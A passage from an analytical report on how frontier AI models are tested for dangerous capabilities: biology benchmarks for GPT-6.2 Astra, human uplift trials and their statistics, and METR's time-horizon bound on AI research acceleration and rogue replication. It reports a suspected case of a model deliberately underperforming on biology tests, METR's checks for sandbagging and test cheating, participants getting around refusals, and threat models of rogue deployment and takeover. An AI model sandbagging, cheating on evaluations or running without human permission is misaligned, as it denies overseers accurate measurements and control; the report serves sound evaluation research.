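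OpenAI also notes that using and coordinating specialised models takes considerable expertise. So when the general model lacks a skill that is available elsewhere, the tester must judge whether the attacker could use that skill, perhaps by having the general model operate the specialised software. Otherwise, a test of the general model alone will underestimate what the attacker can do.

### The biology tests for GPT-6.2

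Biology is harder to test than cybersecurity because testers cannot build a safe practice target for every step of an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has separate tests for its High and Critical thresholds. High means helping a novice make a known threat, and Critical includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published 18 days earlier, lists biology tests for another of the company's models. Some cover knowledge of biological risks, and others cover troubleshooting, which means finding out why a laboratory procedure failed. Those skills bear on High, because a novice who follows published instructions is likely to get stuck. Other tests require the model to predict properties of proteins or viruses, which matters more for Critical, because an expert making something new has no complete set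 of instructions to follow.

Mowshowitz reviewed the results and found that GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower on the High tests than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September, and slightly higher overall on the Critical tests. Outside testers also examined GPT-6.2 Astra, its successor. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers both question sets and longer tasks. The table shows what the model had to do and how it compared with people or earlier results.

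| Test | Task | Comparison | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer difficult questions on virology | Experts with PhD-level training: 21.6% | About 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answer difficult questions on human pathogens | Median expert and GPT-6 Astra | Far above the expert, modestly above GPT-6 Astra |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Answer difficult questions on molecular biology | Median expert and GPT-6 Astra | Far above the expert, below GPT-6 Astra |
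| World-Class Biology | Answer questions that need highly specialised knowledge | Median expert and GPT-6 Astra | Far above the expert, below GPT-6 Astra |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers | Published baselines | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | Get past software that screens orders for synthetic DNA | GPT-6 Astra: 72.8% | 69.8% |

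SecureBio excluded refused answers when scoring the question sets, so the scores reflect the model's knowledge rather than what a member of the public could get from it. The model also scored about 61% on a revised virology test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts are less likely to explain the result.

An expert's score is a lenient pass mark for the High threshold, because a model could score below the experts and still be dangerous. A novice with basic training could benefit from a model that knows less than a PhD virologist. If testers followed the cyber template, they would use the score of people one tier above the novice, perhaps graduate students. The choice hardly matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored almost three times as high as the experts. The virology test therefore cannot support an inability argument for High, and OpenAI classed the model as High.

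The evidence was less clear for Critical. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, the model receives a hypothesis and details of an experiment, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that the model could not recall the answers. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI measures creativity because it thinks creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody anticipated.

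Neither skill is clearly necessary for a model to reach Critical. An expert with a good laboratory could make up for a model's poor predictions by running more experiments, or could supply the creative idea and use the model for other work. So a low score would be weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score would be that it has scientific ability.

Sequitur Research, an outside tester, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a longer task. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify three harmless organisms and check the results, a project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. Once started, it had to plan the work, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without human guidance. According to Mowshowitz, Sequitur found large improvements, but OpenAI's own tests did not. However, OpenAI had not yet set a threshold for a concerning result, so it could not have concluded from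 even a poor score that the model was below Critical.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to search for new threats using a version of the model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might at an early stage. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is some evidence that the model would not give a novice a dangerous new idea. It is weaker evidence that the model falls below the Critical threshold, because that threshold also covers experts, who could bring their own idea and ask only for the steps they lack.

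Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of these tests and deliberately underperformed. Another possible explanation is that the tests measure different skills, since SecureBio found gains in some areas of biology and losses in others. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the uneven results are a reason not to judge a model's ability across all of biology by one test.

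### When models pass every test

A test can become useless for an inability argument long before models reach 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra still gets about 39% of the virology questions wrong, but since it far outscores the experts, its mistakes are no reason to think it would be useless to a novice. Other tests have run out of room altogether:

- On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*.
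- ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, scored 78.5%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra.
- The AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, though Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, notes that a setup error had given it extra access at the start.

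A perfect score also doesn't show how far a model's ability extends, because two models that solve every exercise may differ greatly on harder ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of turning known weaknesses into exploits. A developer could truthfully call the model perfect or unreliable at this work, depending on which test it cited.

The usual remedy is to write harder questions. OpenAI did so for general science with FrontierScience, which has one part at the level of international student olympiads and another on research problems. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad part and 25% on the research part. The research part again leaves room to compare models, but failing it would not show that a model could not help make a known weapon, because that may not require original research. When testers replace an easy proxy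 with a much harder one, they often support a narrower claim. They may be able to show that a model cannot do an expert's hardest work, but no longer that it cannot help a novice.

### Hands-on skill, materials and caution

Biology question sets are often criticized for measuring only knowledge, when building a weapon also takes practical skill and materials. A person may understand why a procedure failed but lack the skill or equipment to carry it out. Newer tests close only part of this gap. Sequitur's simulation included operating instruments, but it assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility and involved no physical work. SecureBio's screening test covers one obstacle to getting materials, the software that checks DNA orders, and someone who got past that software would still be far from making a weapon.

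Developers reply that these tests are meant to err on the side of caution. A test that leaves out real obstacles makes the harm look easier than it is, so testers will sometimes raise a false alarm, but for an inability argument that is safer than missing a real danger. In 2025, OpenAI "decided to treat" the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, wording that does not require proof that the model could help someone build a weapon.

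This reply is convincing for a model that fails the questions, provided the attacker needs the knowledge and has no other source for it. It does not cover help that the questions do not measure. For example, a model might be better at guiding someone through a procedure from photographs than at answering written questions about it.

The cautious verdict also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every leading model passes the tests, they all get the same verdict, whether they would help a novice slightly or a great deal. The developer then has to restrict help that legitimate biologists want without knowing how much danger the restrictions prevent. To find out, testers have to watch people attempt the practical work with and without the model, because more questions of the same kind would not measure this.

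## Measuring how much a model helps a malicious user

To measure uplift, researchers run *human uplift studies*. They randomly assign people to two groups, give both groups the same task, and let only one use the model. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model. Most published studies are about biological weapons. In cybersecurity, developers often test the model alone. For example, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 solve hacking challenges by itself, although one of Anthropic's main worries was that the model would help unsophisticated attackers.

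### How researchers set up the experiment

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, who are very rare, so volunteers stand in for them. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 involved a biological weapon. A trial with student volunteers is weak evidence about a threshold for experts.

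The control group usually gets the internet but no AI model, which takes some effort to enforce. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, on both the devices and the network. Even so, 4 of their 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI to study.

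Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use tasks that leave out part of the real work. Participants may write a plan for an attack, answer questions at a computer, or carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills. Plans are the cheapest to test, but a plan that seems sound can still fail in the laboratory.

Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The scoring rule can matter a lot. Mouton and colleagues had experts rate each plan's biology and logistics from 1 to 9, then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product). A plan rated 9 for logistics and 1 for biology scores 3 this way, but 5 with an ordinary average. The lower score is more realistic because an attack needs both.

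Researchers also have to choose how long participants may work and which version of the model to give them. Time limits have ranged from five hours to eight weeks. For an inability argument, participants should use a version without safeguards, so that nobody mistakes refusals for inability.

### The planning studies of 2024

RAND's study shows how much refusals can interfere with such measurements. In 2023, Mouton and colleagues asked 12 teams of three, most with some experience in biology and in using language models, to plan a biological attack. Each team worked on one of four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two unnamed models. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person.

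The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 out of 9, and the four without averaged 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. All the plans had serious flaws. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

The data support a weaker conclusion. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. With only 12 teams, a model would have had to change the average by about one point to produce a significant result. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet.

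The teams themselves differed more than the two conditions did. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two had little experience with biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of all 15. The third was skilled at getting around refusals and had the best plan, though it owed its biology mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. (Fewer experts graded that plan, and it skipped a discussion stage that had lowered the other teams' scores.)

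OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study in which people worked alone. The company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants had five hours to answer questions on five stages of making a biological threat, from choosing an idea to releasing the agent.

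With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was significant after OpenAI corrected for the many comparisons it made, which raises the standard of evidence for each one. OpenAI notes that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The study also cannot show that experts benefit more than students, because the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one and spent some time trying to get around its refusals.

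OpenAI drew a lesson about statistics from this. Researchers usually design their tests to avoid false positives, so they report an effect only if the evidence for it is strong. When the question is whether a model is dangerous, a false negative can be much more harmful. A developer who follows the usual convention before a release assumes the model is safe unless there is strong evidence that it is dangerous.

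Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither study was conclusive and that both were mainly useful for designing better ones.

### Anthropic's trials on acquiring a weapon

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several later trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, reports that each group had 8 to 10 people, recruited through two contracting firms, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no human uplift trial for the six other companies assessed, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was then 18 months old.

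*Claude 4*, a set of third-party notes on the system card, gives the scores for Claude Opus 4. The control group averaged 25% (± 13 points), and the group with the model averaged 63% (± 13 points). The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it "sufficiently close". Since the company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education, it released Opus 4 with stronger protections. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted by Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

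Anthropic was right not to rely on the 2.8. The ratio would be only 1.3 (50 / 38) if the control group's true average was at the top of its range and the other group's was at the bottom, and 6.3 (76 / 12) in the opposite case. The trial had too few people to show whether the model was above or below the threshold.

A ratio of scores also has a ceiling, which falls as the control group's score rises. The control group scored 25%, so the group with the model had to score 70% to reach the 2.8 threshold. If the control group had scored 40%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 2.5. A more skilled control group can therefore make a model look safer, even if the plans people write with the model are just as good.

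Anthropic presents its results as an update to RAND's and attributes the difference in results to better models. Better models probably explain much of it, but Anthropic also removed the refusals that had slowed RAND's teams, and we cannot tell from comparing the studies how much each change contributed.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Anthropic also ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic procedures. It found no uplift, but even the participants without the model did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. In another pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex procedure with or without OpenAI's o1. The pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result.

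Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They assigned 77 to a group with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

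The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Using only harmless materials, they worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

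Only 4 of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The people with models had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059) overall, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. The second result is weaker evidence because people chose whether to keep coming, and the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons.

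Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that the models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that is 95% likely to contain the true value, given their statistical model) of 0.74 to 2.62. The same analysis puts the effect on the core sequence at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, so multiplying 1.42 by itself three times would overstate it.

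For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because everyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But it suggests that the models helped people get started, even if few of them finished.

In the transcripts, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with models therefore asked for materials sooner, but were no more likely to get the right ones. Many also made little use of the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to look at. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped,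 while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Asking users how useful a model is would therefore be a poor substitute for a trial.

Models helped novices far more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and on three of the four sets with an expert baseline they beat experts who had only the internet. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial, so the small effect in that trial does not mean that the models knew little biology. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that a more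 skilled user could have got more out of them.

### What a null result can rule out

A result of four successes against five shows that the models did not help only if the trial had enough *power*. Power is the probability that a trial would give a significant result if there were a real effect of a given size.

If the true success rate without a model is the control group's 6.6%, and models double it to 13.2%, then on average about 10 of the 77 people with models would succeed, and 5 of the 76 without. That difference would not be significant under the one-sided Fisher's exact test that Hong and colleagues used. With 5 successes in the control group, the group with models needs at least 13 (p = 0.041), since 12 gives p = 0.064. The power is the probability that the group with models reaches the required number, averaged over every possible number of successes in the control group and weighted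 by how likely each is.

| True effect of the models | Success rate with the models | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 2% |
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | 8% |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 29% |
| 3 times | 19.7% | 73% |

If the models had doubled the novices' chance of success, the trial would have had about a 30% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues calculate about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which is nearly the same thing when success is rare. The trial had almost no chance of detecting a 1.4-fold effect, which is close to the researchers' own estimate for a single task.

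The researchers had expected 18.8% to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Detecting a difference that large with 90% power would have required about 75 people per group. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%. If 18.8% of the control group had succeeded, the same trial would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. At the actual rate, a trial would need roughly 380 people per group, rather than 75, for 90% power.

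The study found no effect in eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people, but this is therefore far from showing that there was none. It is modest evidence that the models did not help much. The observed counts are about 2.6 times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the success rate (taking the best-fitting base rate in each case). A reader who considered only these two possibilities, and had thought them equally likely, should now give about 72% probability to no difference.

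The confidence interval supports the same conclusion without requiring a choice between two possibilities. For the core sequence, the measured ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A developer could cite this interval to rule out a ratio above 3, at least for these people and tasks, but not to rule out a doubling.

For an inability argument, developers should therefore decide before the trial how much uplift they would tolerate, then show that the top of the interval is below it. If they only have to report no significant difference, a small, careless trial will serve them better than a large one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this approach by judging uplift against a threshold. It reports a randomised trial with 527 red teams and 67 experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological and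 nuclear weapons. Uplift was below the threshold overall, and biological weapons gave the least concern. Only radiological weapons were slightly above the threshold, which a single result for all the weapons would have hidden.

### Trained participants and newer models

A model might help someone with laboratory training more than it helps a novice, because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. But they also have less to learn, and early planning studies did not settle which effect is larger. OpenAI's study of PhD biologists found no significant uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* also lists a trial that Anthropic ran with 30 experts and Claude 3 in 2024, which found no significant uplift either.

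Later trials found larger effects. When Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to plan the reconstruction of a virus, those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with the internet alone. In 2026, Anthropic ran a virology trial with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on that model's system card, reports average scores of 0.27 out of 1 for the control group and 0.68 for the group that used Mythos Preview as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. By the graders' standard, an average plan would still have failed.

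The ratio for Mythos Preview is about 2.5, almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier. The two trials used different participants and a different task, so the similar ratios do not mean that the models are equally helpful. Nor can a ratio from one trial be compared with a threshold that a company set for another.

For its newer models, Anthropic no longer argues that the help to malicious users is small. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Claude Fable 5 could provide a malicious actor with "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Anthropic bases this on its capability assessments and relies on safeguards to prevent misuse.

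There still appears to be no published laboratory trial with a 2026 model or with experienced biologists. This is a serious gap because a person with some training and a good model may become dangerous before a novice does. The 2025 trial is also a poor guide to current models. Much of the novices' trouble came from wrong DNA sequences and materials, a weakness that developers can fix. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems had already reduced such errors by the time the paper was published, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

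### Determined attackers and months of effort

An attacker may persist longer than a paid volunteer, who can go home when stuck. Hong and colleagues gave their participants 156 hours and forbade them to study the tasks outside the sessions. An attacker may keep trying for a year, which would be about 2,000 hours if they worked full time. They may also read at night, hire help or recruit a friend who has worked in a laboratory.

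Measured uplift depends on how long people have, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a person has a 6.6% chance of success in each eight-week period without a model and 13.2% with one, and that the periods are independent. After one period, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 6.6 percentage points. After six periods, about a year, the chances are 34% and 57%, so the ratio falls to 1.7 but the difference grows to about 24 points. A short trial may therefore overstate the ratio for a patient attacker and greatly understate how many more attackers would succeed. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failure and some never acquire the skill, so these figures show only the direction in which the ratio and difference change.

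The trials were also easier than a real attack in other ways. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the steps, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory and obtain the materials without attracting attention. A model might also help with that, so trials that leave it out could underestimate the uplift.

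No one knows how far these biases offset one another. A developer can correct for some of them by giving participants more time, stronger incentives and better training with the model, but each improvement makes the trial slower. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026. GPT-5 came out while their participants were still working, and Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 by the time they published. A developer who wants to release a model within weeks of training it will usually have to rely on planning trials, computer-based tests and laboratory results from older models.

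## Measuring what a model can do on its own

Testing a model by itself is much quicker than running a laboratory trial, because nobody has to recruit or train volunteers. In November 2025, METR took two weeks to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR considered two kinds of direct harm and judged the risk of both to be low. It extended this judgement to the models OpenAI would build over the following six months, if progress stayed on trend.

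### The two threats

The first threat was that AI systems would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as those without AI. Such rapid progress could worsen many other dangers, especially if someone stole the systems or the developer handled them carelessly. The second was *rogue replication*, in which a model gets the resources it needs to keep running, defends them and prevents people from shutting it down. Barnes's team had looked for an early form of this ability in GPT-4.

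METR regards both as precursors of a takeover, in which AI systems overpower the world's governments and might kill large numbers of people. It argues that a takeover is unlikely if models can do neither, though it may have missed other routes. One possible route is sabotage of the developer's own work, which METR had covered in its assessment of GPT-5 but mostly left out here. METR had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and thought a convincing answer might require much closer cooperation with the developer. It also did not assess misuse or the model's alignment.

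Both threats could arise inside OpenAI before any release, so METR considered future models as well as the finished one. It measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, projected how capable OpenAI's next models could be, and assessed whether even those would be too weak to pose either threat.

### Fitting a time horizon

METR tested the model on 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, from small software actions to research problems that require experiments. For most tasks, it had paid skilled people to do the same work, and it averaged the times of those who succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these people had about five years of relevant experience on average but did not know the particular project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could finish in two hours, though someone familiar with the project might need less time.

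Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

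For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated *h* at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It also estimated that the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. These estimates imply that *b* is about 0.82, which gives the following chances of success on tasks of other lengths.

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
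|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
| 20 hours | 16% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 3% |

The last rows are the least certain, because only 14 of the 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR also tested the model on two software projects that it thought would take a person over 20 hours. The model and an early version of it made a combined five attempts at each project, and all ten failed. If the true chance of success were 16% and the attempts were independent, ten failures would happen about 17% of the time, so this result is compatible with the curve but does little to confirm it.

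A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The interval is wide mainly because a different selection of tasks could have given a different horizon. METR used largely the same tasks for both models, so it could be more confident that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max modestly improved on GPT-5 than that the newer model's horizon was close to 2 hours 42 minutes.

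### From the measurement to a 20-hour bound

METR then worked out a pessimistic forecast:

1. It resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a possible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a possible growth rate for the horizons of OpenAI's models.
2. In each sample, it moved the model's date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release.
3. It extended each sample's growth into the future.
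4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

METR's pessimistic projection for April 2026 was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. April was five months away, and the 60-day shift added two more. Seven months of growth from 2 hours 42 minutes would give roughly 5.4 hours if the horizon doubled every seven months, as it had since 2019, or 9 hours if it doubled every four, as it had more recently. METR's figure is higher because it also allows for the possibility that the starting point was underestimated and that growth might be faster.

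METR then adopted 20 hours as its upper bound because it believed that most other ways of extending the trend would give lower figures. It had chosen the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything about the matter. METR says that confidential information it received later, which outsiders can't check, made it more confident in the 20-hour bound.

Every sample also assumes that the trend continues, so the chance of exceeding the 97.5th-percentile forecast was 2.5% only if it did. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend, and a 50% chance that such a break would push the horizon above the forecast. The total chance of exceeding the forecast would then be about 7% (0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%). METR said it could not rule out such breaks and that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

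### Why METR considered 20 hours too little

A model with a 20-hour horizon would fail about half the time at projects such as playing a Flash video game and then rebuilding it. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so the model would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert program for an unfamiliar board game.

METR considered this far too unreliable for a tenfold acceleration of AI research. If reviewing and correcting the model's work still took people 10% of the original time, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if the model did everything else instantly. At 15%, it could go less than seven times as fast. A tenfold acceleration would require models to automate nearly all the engineering with very little supervision. METR had also found that in early 2025, when models already had time horizons of about an hour,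 AI tools gave experienced open-source programmers little or no gain in productivity, even on short tasks.

A model attempting rogue replication would have to run a complicated operation while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and nobody works against the model. Agents that solved many hour-long programming tasks had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treated its benchmark results as an overestimate of what models could do in the real world.

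A 50% success rate may be the wrong standard for this argument when many copies of a model can try. If a model succeeds at 50% of 20-hour tasks and 80% of five-hour tasks, the curve gives it about an 11% chance of completing a month-long project. If 20 copies tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 90%. METR could answer that the attempts are not independent, because a model often fails at the same task every time, and that early failures would alert the people trying to stop it. So the argument depends less on the 20-hour figure than on the gap between tidy tasks and the real world. METR had good examples of that gap but had not measured it for either threat.

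### What METR took on trust and what it checked

METR could not see how OpenAI had trained the model or what its staff knew about it. It therefore sent OpenAI a list of questions and relied on the answers without verifying them. The main developer assurances were these:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning.
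- The abilities METR measured were in line with the increase in computing power used for training, and there was no special reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work or tests, and did not let it do security-critical work without some human oversight.
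- OpenAI had shared confidential information relevant to the 20-hour bound.

The measured horizon depends heavily on the assurance about techniques, because outside testers with two weeks cannot learn to use a model as well as a company that has worked with it for months. If OpenAI had withheld a tool that doubled performance, METR would have had little chance of discovering it.

METR could check other possible errors itself, and it recalculated the horizon under different assumptions.

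| Possible error | What METR did | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks were broken or unclear | Removed seven of them | 3 h 28 min |
| METR was too strict about cheating | Counted successful cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both | Made both changes | About 5 h 15 min (interval 2 h to 17.4 h) |
| OpenAI's own programming scaffold worked better | Ran the model in that scaffold, on slightly different tasks | Under 1 h |

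None of these estimates would have changed METR's verdict. METR also checked whether the tasks were hard enough by constructing a hypothetical agent that matched the best model's performance on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven doubtful tasks. The suite could therefore measure a horizon well above 2 hours 42 minutes, but METR had not similarly shown that the suite could measure one of 20 hours.

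Sandbagging was harder to rule out. METR examined 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no sign that it had considered underperforming, but admitted that it might have missed any direct evidence.

OpenAI told METR on 12 November that a bug might have affected the model METR was testing. METR collected its main results again and sent OpenAI a draft two days later. A confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the assessment as robust oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

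### How the forecast held up

The forecast covered only OpenAI's models, and few published measurements can test it. METR tested GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Aigazine, a small news site, reports that the model's time horizon was 6.5 hours, well below both 13 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours.

The comparison is not exact, because METR (2026) had changed its task suite in January. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This change alone raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. If it raised GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon by the same proportion, the model's 6.5 hours would correspond to about 4.2 hours on the old suite, even further below the bound. A weakness of the new suite is that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

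Another developer's model did much better. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. In March, METR corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its measurements. The February estimate was roughly the worst case that METR had forecast for OpenAI in April. That forecast covered only OpenAI, so a reader who took it as a limit on AI in general would have been wrong.

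By May, METR could no longer have checked the 20-hour bound reliably. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that this is because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

METR had meanwhile assessed the threats more directly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. This finding is compatible with the November forecast, which concerned whether models could acquire resources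 and defend them. But the margin of safety had shrunk, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The argument that 20-hour tasks were still too hard had also weakened. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. In one benchmark, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the source code, much as METR's Flash game example required. They remained clearly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Those weaknesses support METR's view that real operations are harder than its tasks, but a benchmark of well-defined software tasks cannot show when the weaknesses will disappear.

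### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

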